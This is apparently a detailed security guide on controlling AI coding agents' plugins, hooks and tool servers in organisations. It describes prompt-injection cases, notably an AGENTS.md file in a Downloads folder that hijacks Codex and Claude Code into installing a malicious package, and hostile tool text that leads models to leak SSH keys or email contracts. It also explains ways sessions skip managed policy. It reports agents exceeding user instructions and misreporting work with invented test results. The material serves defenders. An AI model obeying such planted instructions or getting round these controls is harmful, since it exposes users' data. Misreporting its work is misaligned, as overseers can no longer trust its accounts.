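The second switch stops hooks in plugins that Claude Desktop delivers, even those from a "required" marketplace. To keep those hooks running, the administrator must also register the plugin's marketplace and enable the plugin in Claude Code's managed settings. Claude Code then downloads its own copy, which follows a branch or tag rather than the commit the administrator pinned for Claude Desktop.

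Some organisations want certain hooks to run for everyone, for instance to record prompts. A hook in a required plugin is easy to distribute, but users can turn it off in a local coding session. If Claude Code tries to download the plugin and fails, the session continues without the hook and shows no warning. Anthropic therefore recommends writing essential hooks directly in the managed settings and storing their scripts where users can't change them.

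Even a working hook can miss data. Claude Desktop sends the first message of a conversation to the model provider in a separate request to generate a title, and that request doesn't pass through hooks. If a hook blocks a first message because it contains a customer's bank details, the provider still receives them through the title request.

### Copilot, Codex and code editors

In June, GitHub (2026) released a public preview of a marketplace allowlist for Copilot's command-line program and VS Code. Copilot installs plugins only from the marketplaces on the list. The setting has the same name as Claude Code's, `strictKnownMarketplaces`, but an organisation that uses both agents has to maintain both lists. Copilot fetches its setting automatically for people with a licence through their company.

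Neither list controls ordinary editor extensions. Since late 2024, VS Code has had a separate policy, `AllowedExtensions`, that can permit them by publisher, name or version. Cursor builds on VS Code's code but runs its own marketplace, so administrators should test the policy there before relying on it. Rules based on publisher or version would not have stopped the tampered Claude Code extension.

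OpenAI's list of approved servers for Codex covers only tool servers, so organisations that use Codex need another way to control the skills and hooks in a plugin.

### Settings for office staff and developers

Suppose a company runs Claude Desktop with its own model provider. Office staff use it for chat and Cowork, while developers also write code with it and use Claude Code in a terminal. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Deployment Options for Claude Desktop with New Controls* reports that chat, Cowork and Code have separate policy keys, so the company can turn Code off for office staff. It can send each group its own device profile.

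| Setting | Office staff | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Coding sessions in Claude Desktop | Off | On |
| `deploymentMode` | "3p" | "3p" |
| `isDesktopExtensionEnabled` | false | false |
| `isLocalDevMcpEnabled` | false | false |
| `managedMcpServers` | Mail, calendar and documents | The same, plus the bug tracker |
| `allowedPluginMarketplaces` | Office marketplace, pinned and "required" | Developer marketplace, pinned and "available" |
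| `userPluginMarketplacesEnabled` | false | false |
| `userPluginUploadsEnabled` | false | false |
| `skillCreationEnabled` and `skillScanningEnabled` | true | true |
| `allowedPluginMcpServers` | Empty list | Not set |
| Claude Code managed settings | None | The file below, plus a server allowlist |

**Office staff** get a small set of tools that work without any setup. The administrator supplies every server and locks each tool, and the empty list prevents plugins from adding more servers. The office plugins can then consist mostly of written instructions. Making them "required" keeps everyone on the same version, and hosting them on a web server avoids the need for Git.

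Staff can still write skills, because much of the benefit comes from people describing their own routine work. A scanner checks those skills, and blocking plugin uploads removes the obvious way to bypass it.

**Developers** choose their plugins from a larger catalogue, since a web designer and a database engineer need different ones. The company blocks local servers in Claude Desktop because the setting there allows either all of them or none. Developers who need a local server use Claude Code in a terminal, where the company can use the server allowlist to approve individual commands.

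Leaving `allowedPluginMcpServers` unset lets reviewed plugins connect to their remote servers. Setting it to any value would also block the servers that developers and projects configure for Claude Code within the desktop application. Blocking uploads mainly affects developers who write plugins, and the administrator can give them a second marketplace for testing.

The developers' Claude Code settings would include the following:

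```json
{
  "parentSettingsBehavior": "merge",
  "allowManagedHooksOnly": true,
  "strictKnownMarketplaces": [
    {
      "source": "github",
      "repo": "example-org/dev-plugins",
      "ref": "v1.4.0"
    }
  ],
  "extraKnownMarketplaces": {
    "example-dev": {
      "source": {
        "source": "github",
        "repo": "example-org/dev-plugins",
        "ref": "v1.4.0"
      }
    }
  },
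  "enabledPlugins": { "format-code@example-dev": true }
}
```

The first line keeps Claude Desktop's restrictions in force during coding sessions. The hook setting blocks hooks that developers write or download, so the administrator should ask which ones they use before applying the policy. The last line restores a hook that most developers want, which tidies code after each edit.

The file names a tag because Claude Code's own copy of the marketplace can't follow the commit pinned for Claude Desktop. The company should therefore stop people from moving tags in that repository, and change the tag and the commit together at each update.

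Before a wider rollout, the administrator can test one computer from each group. In Claude Code, the `/status` command shows which managed settings are in force. In Claude Desktop, the diagnostic report under Help > Troubleshooting lists plugin servers that the application skipped, with the reasons.

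## What do these restrictions leave uncovered?

The example policy for office staff contains no Claude Code settings because those employees don't write code. But if one of them installs Claude Code on a work laptop and runs it in a terminal, Claude Desktop's marketplace limits don't apply. Those limits don't apply to OpenAI's Codex either, and a personal laptop has no policy.

An administrator can close part of this gap by sending Claude Code's managed settings to every device, even those whose users have no reason to run Claude Code. Every other agent program needs its own policy, and device management can block programs that don't have one. These measures don't help with devices the organisation doesn't manage. Anthropic describes the settings it delivers from its admin console as "a client-side control, not a security boundary", and warns that a user of an unmanaged device can bypass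 them without administrator rights.

When a developer uses Claude Desktop to work on a remote machine over SSH, Claude Code on that machine doesn't read the managed settings on the developer's laptop, so the remote machine needs its own.

Files written for one program can also affect another. In Claude Desktop's own-provider edition, coding sessions can load remote servers from Claude Code's configuration, even when `isLocalDevMcpEnabled` is false. They also load skills from Claude Code's `.claude/skills` folders, which the desktop skill scanner does not check.

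### Sessions that never receive the policy

Claude Code fetches console settings from the organisation that owns the credential in use. An API key from the Claude Console, Anthropic's site for developers, belongs to a different organisation from the company's Team or Enterprise plan. An automated job that uses such a key therefore doesn't receive the plan's policy, even if the same company pays for both.

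Some sessions don't try to fetch the settings at all:

- sessions that get their API key from a helper script
- sessions in which the user has set an environment variable that sends model requests to a cloud provider or another address
- Cowork sessions in Claude Desktop, which follow other policies

The `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` setting makes Claude Code exit when a fetch fails, but it doesn't close this gap because a session that skips the fetch starts normally. One variable in a developer's terminal is enough to make a session skip it. An administrator can't clear that variable from the console, since the correction would arrive through the skipped fetch.

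Putting the managed settings on the device or the machine that runs the job is more reliable. For automated jobs, an administrator can also replace the API key with a sign-in token from the company's plan. The command `claude doctor` shows whether Claude Code loaded the console settings, failed to load them, found none or skipped the fetch.

### When settings arrive late

On a device's first launch, Claude Code may run briefly without console settings. On later launches, it starts with the copy it saved after the last successful fetch. If it can't fetch the current settings, it keeps using that copy and displays a warning in interactive sessions. An old policy is usually better than none, but it won't include any server blocks the administrator has added since the last successful fetch.

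A running session fetches changes only once an hour, so in an emergency an administrator should ask users to restart the program.

Claude Code treats the servers an organisation supplies through `managedMcpServers` more cautiously. It waits up to 30 seconds for Anthropic's service to confirm the saved list and, if that fails, starts the session without those servers. Users may lose tools they need, but they don't connect to an address the organisation has since withdrawn.

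A new hook can delay an unrelated restriction. Hooks run commands, so users in interactive sessions must approve console settings that contain them. If a user refuses, Claude Code exits. If the session can't display the approval request, Claude Code keeps the last settings the user approved. An administrator who needs to block a server urgently should therefore send the block before adding any new hooks.

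Deleting a policy can also take time to have an effect. If an administrator clears the console settings so that a device's own policy can take over, Claude Code keeps applying its saved copy of those settings until its next successful fetch.

### Connectors from the user's account

A connector that someone adds on claude.ai also appears in Claude Code when they sign in with the same account, even if no configuration file on the computer mentions it. According to Anthropic's guide to MCP in Claude Code, the controls that apply depend on where the session runs.

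| Session | How the connector arrives | What restricts it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code in a terminal | Claude Code fetches it from claude.ai | Server allowlists and denylists. A managed-mcp.json file normally removes it |
| Cloud session | The cloud host delivers it | Server lists that reach the session, but ordinary address entries don't match |
| Local or SSH coding session in standard Claude Desktop | The desktop application delivers it | The organisation's settings on claude.ai |

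In cloud sessions, a proxy changes each connector's address before Claude Code checks it. A denylist entry for the original address therefore doesn't block the connector, and an address allowlist may block a connector the administrator meant to permit.

The desktop application creates a larger gap, because neither a locked allowlist nor an empty `managed-mcp.json` file affects the connectors it delivers. An administrator has to block those connectors' tools in the claude.ai organisation settings, or have an owner remove the connectors there. Only administrators can add connectors on Team and Enterprise plans, but users can still add them to a personal account. The `forceLoginOrgUUID` policy prevents users from switching to that account.

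Organisation settings can also require approval each time the agent uses a connector's tool. Claude Code enforces this in a terminal, even for users who have turned off ordinary approval prompts. The requirement doesn't apply to coding sessions in the desktop application, which use their normal permission rules. If a tool must never run without approval in those sessions, blocking it is safer.

### What remains after a block

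Turning on the extension allowlist in standard Claude Desktop deletes the extensions people have installed. However, Anthropic notes that when an administrator sets `userPluginMarketplacesEnabled` to false in the own-provider edition, plugins from outside marketplaces stop loading but stay on the device. They become available again if an administrator lifts the restriction.

When an administrator deletes a plugin from the system folder for organisation plugins, Claude Desktop versions before 1.46388.1 leave each user's installed copy in place. An administrator withdrawing a harmful plugin therefore needs to check which version of Claude Desktop each device runs.

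A user's sign-in can remain valid after a plugin is removed or its server is blocked. Blocking a remote server stops new sessions from connecting to it, but doesn't cancel the access token the program stored when the user signed in. On Windows and Linux, the own-provider edition stores tokens for plugin servers in an unencrypted file, where malware running as the user could copy them. To end the access, an administrator or user has to revoke the token at the service that issued it.

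In Claude Code, removing a remote server deletes the stored token but doesn't revoke it, so any stolen copy remains usable. Running `claude mcp logout` followed by the server's name before removing the server revokes the token, if the service supports this.

Claude Desktop lets a user approve one of a plugin server's tools for all future tasks. A stricter policy overrides that approval but doesn't delete it, so the tool can run without a prompt again if the administrator later relaxes the policy. Users can delete these approvals on the plugin's page.

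### Servers that need no marketplace

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes how the company stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing function-color, a known malicious npm package. The instruction to install it came from a file named AGENTS.md in the customer's Downloads folder, so the attack didn't rely on a marketplace or a code repository.

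Coding agents look for files with this name in the folder where they start and treat the contents as standing instructions. This one looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, but near the end it presented the installation as a step to complete before the user's task. According to Forever, the file makes the agent rewrite its own configuration, and the attacker can then run code on the computer or take the user's login token.

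Nobody knows how the file reached the customer's computer. Forever showed that a web page can save a file there without a click and choose its name and contents. Operating systems restrict downloaded programs, but an agent can read a downloaded text file immediately.

Forever then tested the original file on Codex in an isolated virtual machine, and Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts, according to *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026). Forever also reproduced the attack on Claude Code. Since September, Claude Code has read AGENTS.md when a folder has no CLAUDE.md, its own instruction file.

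The only evidence of real attacks is one incident on a customer's machine, where Forever's monitoring blocked the installation before any code ran. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) points out that Forever sells monitoring for AI agents. According to Forever's records, about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder, but a company may be included in that figure even if only one employee does so.

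An agent's configuration file also lists its tool servers. An agent that can edit this file can add a server without using a marketplace, so a marketplace allowlist doesn't apply. A locked server allowlist still applies, regardless of who added the server. If that allowlist isn't locked, the agent could widen it too.

Even a locked server allowlist wouldn't have stopped function-color, because an agent can install a package with an ordinary command. Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because the agents followed the instruction file as designed. Users can avoid this route by starting agents only in project folders, where a web page can't place files.

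An agent can also install an unsafe server when no attacker is involved. In *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, Zorz (2026) reports that agents install abandoned servers that appear in their training data. These servers have serious flaws that nobody is fixing. A user who asks an agent to connect a database may therefore get one of these servers without choosing it.

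### Finding what is in use

No single record shows every server, so administrators have to compare several.

| Record | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration files | Servers set up on the device, including unused ones | Connectors from the user's account |
| Process records | Local servers while they run | Remote servers |
| Network records from the device | Connections to remote servers | Local servers that don't use the network |
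| Claude Code usage records | Servers and tools that the agent called | Servers that it loaded but never called, and other agent programs |

**Configuration files** are the best place to start looking for servers, because they can reveal a server before anyone uses it. The search has to include project folders and plugins as well as each program's main settings. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026) documents the files that Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity CLI leave on a device, and includes guidance for defenders. Attackers can use this information too, because programs running as the user can often read these files.

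The command `claude mcp list` hides blocked servers, so it cannot replace this search. Entries for those servers may still be in the configuration, and the servers could load again if the policy fails to arrive.

**Process records** show which programs are running. tianpan.co's *Shadow MCP* (2026) recommends listing every process that listens on a network port, including ports that only the same computer can reach, and calls this "the closest thing to ground truth". But the list misses many local servers. WorkOS explains that these communicate with the agent through a pipe and don't need a port. Security software that records which program started each process can find these servers by looking for processes started by an agent.

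**Network records** work best when software on the device collects them, because encrypted connections can look like normal web traffic when monitored from the office network. A record of server addresses doesn't identify local servers, but it can still reveal suspicious activity, such as a device contacting the same internal system every thirty seconds for hours.

Claude Code exports usage records through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for monitoring data. The records include server and tool names if an administrator sets `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` to 1, but they could miss a malicious local server that does its damage at start-up.

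Management consoles can show very different totals for the same organisation. *Going Deeper* (Trent, 2026) describes an organisation with 122 MCP connections in its Microsoft 365 admin center and five MCP servers in its security dashboard. Both numbers could be correct, because the admin center lists connectors that are available or turned on for Copilot, while the dashboard shows what Microsoft's Defender security software can currently detect.

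### How many servers are unapproved

The most direct estimate comes from Clutch Security's 2025 analysis of how businesses use MCP. *MCP Servers Under the Microscope*, by nhi-mgmt-group, summarises the results for an average organisation of 10,000 people. About 15% of employees run tool servers, roughly two each, for a total of 3,056. Clutch classes 1,161 of these (38%) as unofficial.

The exact totals suggest more precision than the estimate supports. The 3,056 figure, for example, is 1,528 employees multiplied by two. "Unofficial" also doesn't mean "unapproved", since an employer may have approved an independent developer's server or never reviewed one from a well-known company.

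Another security company, Reco, found that IT departments didn't oversee 80% of the AI tools in use, according to SC Media's *Shadow AI surges as 80% of employee AI tools evade IT oversight*. It also found about 414 unsanctioned AI tools per 1,000 employees at small and medium-sized companies. Both figures include browser extensions and other AI tools, so neither shows how many tool servers are unapproved. Lagonsin (2026), in *Four in five AI tools lack IT oversight, Reco finds*, says the report's records came from 62 large enterprises.

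Reco also analysed 500 tool servers published on npm and found that 40% could run commands, access local files and send data over the network. This figure describes published servers, not the ones on employees' computers, but it suggests which unknown servers to examine first.

Network records give a narrower view. dope.security's *MCP Servers Are the New Shadow IT* reports 56 domains serving MCP traffic across 10,000 devices. Most of the examples are well-known business services, but the company also found servers built by customers or independent developers. It says IT teams "almost certainly" didn't know about those, but this is a guess, because it didn't measure whether the servers had been approved.

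The 2025 estimate is probably too low for late 2026. Pluto Security's *the mcp debrief* reports that the number of different tool servers on employee devices grew 72–98% from May to August 2026. That finding comes from only four customers, and the growth includes servers their employers may have approved. All of these companies sell security products, and customers who buy monitoring may differ from other organisations. An administrator's own inventory is therefore a better basis for policy than their averages.

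## What limits the damage when an approved tool turns out to be harmful?

An approved server can turn harmful through a malicious update, a flaw that nobody found in review, or hostile text that it passes to the model. An allowlist no longer helps, because the server is already on it. The damage then depends on what the server can reach and whether anything checks the agent's calls.

Several controls keep working after installation, at different points in a request.

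| Control | Where it acts | What it can observe | What it misses | Harm it mainly reduces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process isolation | Around the server process, from launch | Files and devices the process tries to open | Misuse of the files it may open | Malicious code and exploited flaws |
| Outgoing-connection limits | Between the process and the network | Where each connection goes | Data sent to a permitted address or back to the agent | Theft by malicious code |
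| Per-tool rules and approval | In the agent program, before a call | The tool's name and inputs | What the server's code does | Text that steers the model |
| Narrow credentials | At the service that receives the request | The access token and the requested action | Whether the user wanted the action | Misused authority |
| Gateway | Between the agent program and its servers | Tool descriptions, calls and results | A local server's own use of the disk and network | Text that steers the model, and misused authority |

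### Process isolation

Approving a tool call doesn't limit what the server process does next. *My Credentials, Please* describes a flaw in Anthropic's tool server for Git. Its git_add tool was supposed to accept only files from the user's project but didn't check their paths, so hostile text could lead the model to add the user's private SSH key. A second call, for the pending changes, then returned the key's contents to the model. Both calls looked routine, and the operating system let the server read the key because it had the user's permissions. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw.

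Isolation makes the operating system refuse when a harmful tool tries to read files it hasn't been given access to. A sandbox lets a process open only certain files and connections. A container gives the process a separate view of the disk, with only the folders someone has attached. A virtual machine runs the process in a second operating system, which is harder to break out of but uses more memory. All three apply from the moment the server starts, before any approval prompt for a tool call could appear.

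The study with the Git example includes 150 confirmed cases of this kind. In each one, a sandbox stopped the attack and still let a normal request through. The 150 cases don't show how often sandboxes succeed, because the study includes only cases where the sandbox did both.

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of what isolation can't stop. The system it describes runs each server in a container with only the permissions listed in a short file. The researchers assessed it against 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. It could stop the attacks from eight servers but not those from five others, and it could stop only some of the attacks from the remaining server. For example, it prevented a maps server from contacting an attacker's address. It couldn't prevent a poisoned tool description from redirecting a cryptocurrency payment,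 because the payment used a permitted connection.

The container added at most about 0.4 seconds to a server's start and less than a millisecond to each later operation. Writing the permission lists is harder. For 20 of 48 servers, the list generated by a language model differed from the one the researchers wrote by hand. Most of the errors left out a permission, which could stop a legitimate feature from working.

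*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 41 of them, a sandbox either blocked legitimate work, such as software builds, or left important files exposed. Repeated requests to leave the sandbox also led users to turn it off. In a separate test of 112 routine file tasks, Google's Gemini CLI completed 75%, mainly because its rules blocked access to files outside the project folder. Claude Code, which usually asked the user instead, completed 98%.

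A sandbox may not cover tool servers. According to Anthropic, the sandbox built into Claude Code restricts the shell commands that the agent runs, but local servers and command hooks still run with the user's full access. Running all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox program places the servers and hooks under the same restrictions as the agent. However, every server can then reach whatever the agent needs for its work. Giving each server its own sandbox is stricter but requires maintaining more settings.

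Careless settings can undo the isolation. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, warns against giving a container access to Docker's control socket. A server with that access can start a second container with the whole disk attached. Docker also warns that an agent restricted to a folder can read and change a file outside it if the folder contains a hard link, which is a second name for that file.

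### Limits on outgoing connections

A firewall around the server can block connections to any address that isn't on a permitted list. This can stop a malicious server from sending files to its author or downloading more malware. But the firewall usually can't read encrypted traffic, so it can't distinguish a normal request to a permitted service from one that carries stolen data. If the list includes a public file-sharing service, for example, the attacker can open an account there and have the server upload stolen files to it.

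Most servers need some outgoing network access, so they need a list of allowed addresses rather than a complete block. Bühler and colleagues generated permission lists for 296 popular servers, and 83.1% of the lists included outgoing network access.

The researchers' container looks up the permitted host names at launch and allows connections only to the IP addresses it finds. This is simple, but if a service later moves to a new address, the tool server would lose its connection to it. Several websites can also share one address, so the rule may permit more than the administrator intended.

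Anthropic recommends limiting file access and network access together. Malicious code with unrestricted file access may be able to escape a network limit by changing files. A file limit alone still lets the code send out everything in the permitted folder.

Even together, the two limits apply only to the process they surround. The agent can still pass one server's output to another server that has network access, as in the garden party example. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) also points out this weakness of network isolation.

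### A malicious update to a file server

Suppose a company approves a local server that lets an agent read and edit a folder of contracts. The agent is also connected to a mail server. The file server later receives a malicious update, which arrives under the approved name because the company didn't pin the version. The new code looks for SSH keys, copies the contracts and tries to send everything to an attacker.

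Without containment, a harmful server can steal data as soon as the agent program starts it. Its code can read any file the user can, and nothing restricts its network connections. Bühler and colleagues built a server to steal an SSH key, and without a sandbox it read the key and sent it out.

**With a restricted folder**, the server can't open the SSH key, but it can still send the attacker the contracts, which have to be in the folder for the server to do its job.

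If the server is restricted to one folder and has no outgoing network access, it can't send the contracts itself. A file server doesn't need the internet for its normal work, so the block causes the user little inconvenience.

| What is at risk | No containment | Restricted folder | Restricted folder and no outgoing network access |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSH keys and other private files | The attacker can take them | Out of reach | Out of reach |
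| The contracts | The attacker can take them | The attacker can take them | The server can't send them directly |
| Accuracy of the contracts | The server can change or delete them | The server can change or delete them | The server can change or delete them |
| The agent's other tools | Hostile text can misuse them | Hostile text can misuse them | Hostile text can misuse them |

The last row leaves the attacker another way to get the contracts. The file server can return a contract along with an instruction to email it to an outside address. If the model complies, the mail server sends the contract over a connection that the file server's limits don't cover.

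Read-only access would protect the contracts from changes, but it would also stop the agent from editing them. In a software project, a server with write access could also alter a build script in the permitted folder. A developer who later ran that script outside the sandbox would run the attacker's code with full rights.

The network block also has to be in place before any of the server's code can read the contracts folder. The container that Bühler and colleagues built installs the server's package first and closes the network afterwards. If the folder is already attached, a malicious install script could send the contracts out before the network closes. An administrator can avoid this by building the container in advance, without the folder, and starting the server from that saved copy. This also stops the server from fetching a new version each time it starts.

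### Per-tool rules and human approval

An agent program applies its "allow", "ask" and "block" rules after the model chooses a tool and before the call reaches the server. If the administrator in the contracts example blocks the mail server's send tool, the model can't email a contract even if it follows the hostile instruction. However, the user then has to send every message by hand.

An "ask" rule keeps the send tool available, but it prevents harm only if the user notices a bad call. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure doesn't show how often people miss a dangerous one.

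Anthropic also tested how well people catch dangerous commands when reviewing an agent's actions, according to the developer site Hyrax. Testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier, a model that reviews each action in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic sells the product that contains the classifier, so it has an interest in this result.

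BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?* reports that the classifier wrongly stopped 0.4% of 10,000 real requests, and missed 17% of 52 actions that went beyond the user's instructions and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial data leaks. Anthropic still recommends using auto mode in isolated environments.

People without a software background did better with everyday tasks, though they still approved many actions they hadn't requested. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The assigned tasks required 11 of the agent's 18 actions. The other seven went beyond those tasks, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

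Participants who were asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unnecessary actions and completed 94.1% of the necessary ones. A second group, prompted only for ten actions that a model had selected for review, blocked fewer of the unnecessary actions (53.9%) but completed slightly more of the necessary ones (96.9%).

A third group set their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, but blocked only about 40% of the unnecessary actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the unnecessary actions they saw. An administrator who wants a firm limit therefore needs to block the tool rather than rely on "ask".

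Some of these approvals may come from habit or pressure to finish the work, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners. One interviewee refused several requests, and the agent then tried another approach. Blocking one tool may likewise leave the same action available through another.

Approval prompts can also contain too little information. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a short command that runs a setup script. It looks ordinary, but approving it permits everything in the script. A prompt for a tool call has the same weakness.

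### Narrow and short-lived credentials

A per-tool rule controls what the model can request, but a malicious mail tool server can use its access token to contact the mail service directly, without a request from the model. If the token permits only reading mail and saving drafts, the mail service will reject any request to send a message, regardless of which program makes the request.

*Enterprise-Grade Security for the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Narajala and Habler, 2025) recommends tokens that expire quickly and grant only the necessary permissions. It also recommends tying each token to a secret held by the program that received it, so that someone who steals only the token can't use it elsewhere.

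These measures don't stop a malicious server from misusing its own token while the token is valid. A token that can read a mailbox can expose every message in it, even if the token expires within an hour. If the server can renew the token automatically, the short lifetime offers little protection until someone revokes that ability.

Local servers often receive access keys through environment variables, and they may inherit variables meant for other programs. Bühler and colleagues found that 79.6% of the permission lists they generated included permission to read environment variables. One developer asked that access be limited to the variables the server used. The researchers' container can enforce that limit, so a weather server, for example, doesn't receive the key to a company database.

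### Gateways

A gateway is a program between the agent and its servers that can apply one set of rules to all of them. It can hide unwanted tools, check the inputs of each call and search the results for confidential data. In the Git example, it could have detected the SSH key in the server's reply, but not if the server had sent the key straight to an attacker.

The gateway covers only the servers that connect through it. If an agent program starts a local server itself, the two normally exchange messages directly. To cover that server, an administrator has to route those messages through the gateway and prevent users from adding a direct connection.

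*GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven gateways in their default settings. Four give the model every server's full tool list. The other three let the model search for the tools it needs, so it receives fewer descriptions. The researchers planted hostile instructions either in the tools or in the data the tools returned.

| Model, with OpenAI's agent software | Type of gateway | Attacks that succeeded | Normal tasks completed |
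|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Full list | 47.2% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Search | 30.9% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | Full list | 60.5% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | Search | 19.6% | 47.5% |

Search gateways reduced successful attacks with both models. With GPT-5.1 they also kept the agent from doing much of its normal work, and some attacks failed only because the agent could no longer use its tools properly. The results come from a single run of each test.

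Nearly all the benefit came from keeping hostile tools out of the model's context. The search gateways were no better at stopping hostile text in the data tools returned. They would probably help little in the contracts example, because the user wants the file server and the model would look it up.

A gateway can also sort tools by what they do and apply a rule to each group. Yan built a small version of this, in which a language model labels each tool from its name, description and inputs. In a simulation with 120 tools, rules that banned a type of action missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped and blocked 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut the misses to 11% but raised the share of unnecessary interruptions to 7%. Yan didn't test deliberately misleading descriptions, which a malicious update could easily include.

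Checking tool calls against simple rules adds almost no delay. In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), checking an access list added at most 0.1 milliseconds to a file-copying task that took about 2.3 milliseconds. Using a language model to judge every call would take much longer.

### Recalling a harmful server

When an approved server turns out to be harmful, the administrator should first stop the copies already running. A new block may not reach an open session immediately, so the administrator should end the server process or close the agent program on each device. If the server ran without containment, disconnecting the device from the network also cuts off any other malware the server installed.

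The administrator can then **block the server** so it doesn't return when the agent program next starts. Claude Code matches local commands exactly, so a denylist entry for one version won't stop another. The administrator should therefore also remove the server's approval from a locked allowlist.

**Removing the server** means deleting its settings, its package and any plugin that could reinstall it. Investigators should first save a copy of the package and the logs. If the malicious code ran with the user's full rights, it may have left scripts elsewhere, as the tampered Claude Code extension did. Wiping the device and reinstalling its operating system can be safer than trying to find them all.

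Administrators have to **revoke credentials** at the services that issued them, because a sign-in can stay valid after the server is removed. They should cancel the server's tokens, including any that can renew access, and replace its access keys. If the server could read browser data or SSH keys, the user's other sign-ins and keys need replacing too. All of this should be done on a clean device, so the malware can't copy the new credentials.

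Investigators can then check the logs to see what the server accessed. They should start from the date the harmful version first reached each device, which may be weeks before anyone noticed the problem.

| Record | What it can show | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway or agent program | Tool calls, and sometimes their inputs and results | Anything the server did without a call |
| Security software on the device | Programs started, files opened and connections made | Events that nobody set it to record |
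| Mail, cloud and other online services | Actions taken with the server's credentials | Files copied from the device |

Narajala and Habler recommend tracing each request from sign-in through to the tool call, and watching important files for unauthorised changes. An organisation has to set up both before an incident. Even detailed logs may not reveal an attack, because requests made with a stolen token can look like the user's normal work.

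An agent's own account of what happened isn't reliable. In the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues studied, agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the cases where their reaction was known. In another 11%, they gave false information, such as invented test results.

If no record shows which files the server opened, investigators should assume that it read everything it could. An uncontained file server could have read every key and document in the user's account. If the server was confined to the contracts folder, investigators only need to assume that it read the files there, but they should still check whether the agent passed any contracts to another tool.

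The company may also have to restore contracts that the server changed. Zhong and colleagues found that 40% of cases with a known outcome involved permanent loss. They built a file system that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. In eight of 11 tests with hidden destructive effects, the agent reversed the damage itself, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. This protection would cover a local server's changes only if the server ran inside the same file system. No file system can recall a contract that has already left the device.

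## How should an organisation decide which tools to approve?

An administrator who can block, pin and isolate tools still has to decide which ones to allow, and that decision depends mainly on the answers to six questions. The reviewer should write them down, because a later change to any answer may be a reason to withdraw approval.

| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Who publishes the tool, and who operates it? | Either could change it, and an attacker could take over either |
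| What data and actions can it reach? | This determines the worst outcome |
| Where does it run? | A local server has the user's rights, while a remote one receives whatever the agent sends |
| How does it update? | The version in use may differ from the one the reviewer saw |
| What other tools will the agent have? | Tools that are safe separately can leak data together |
| Could the user manage with less access? | A smaller request may remove most of the risk |

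Stars and download counts aren't on the list because they are poor evidence of safety.

Even the publisher can be hard to identify. In 2025, Errico and colleagues found two Python packages named slack-mcp-server and slack-mcp-server-v2, either of which could be mistaken for Slack's own, when Slack had no official tool server. An organisation can avoid this mistake by starting from the service's website instead of a package search.

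A company that hosts a server for its developer is also an operator. SC Media's *MCP servers emerge as new supply chain risk as real attacks accelerate* describes a flaw at Smithery, which lists and hosts servers. Attackers could use it to read files on the machine that built the servers, including a token with broad control over more than 3,000 of them. Reviewing one server's code wouldn't have revealed the flaw.

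To judge a tool's reach, the reviewer has to check what its credentials permit as well as its stated purpose. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) gives the example of GitHub's tool server, which could act across all of a user's repositories. A malicious tool could therefore copy private material into a public repository. A token limited to one repository would greatly reduce the amount of material such a tool could steal.

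An organisation can save time by first asking whether less access would be enough. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, suggests considering other ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping low-value tasks. For example, someone who requests a mailbox tool server to find invoices may only need an export of one folder.

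### What the published guidance recommends

The most detailed approval process comes from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance. Pomerium's *MCP Governance* (2026) summarises version 1.0 of OWASP's governance framework, which sorts servers into five tiers according to each server's riskiest tool.

| Tier | What the server can do | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Read public data, such as weather forecasts | Anyone authorised to do a light review |
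| 1 | Read internal data that isn't sensitive | Security team and business owner |
| 2 | Read sensitive data, such as staff records | Security team, data owner and privacy team |
| 3 | Change things, such as by posting messages | Security architects and platform owner |
| 4 | Use critical powers, such as cloud administration | Chief information security officer or risk board |

Token passthrough, unauthenticated write access over the web, and production credentials in a local server's configuration are among the faults that rule out a server in any tier. The framework also requires a named owner, a written scope, logging and a review, unless the organisation formally accepts the risk of going without them.

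A server that passes these checks gets a score from 1 to 5 on each of eight factors, such as data sensitivity and reversibility. A single 5 makes the overall rating at least "High", so even a server with a total of 12 out of 40 can count as high-risk.

The six agencies are stricter than OWASP about what agents should be allowed to do. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to limit them to approved tools and versions that someone regularly checks. OWASP's framework allows even critical powers if a senior enough person approves them.

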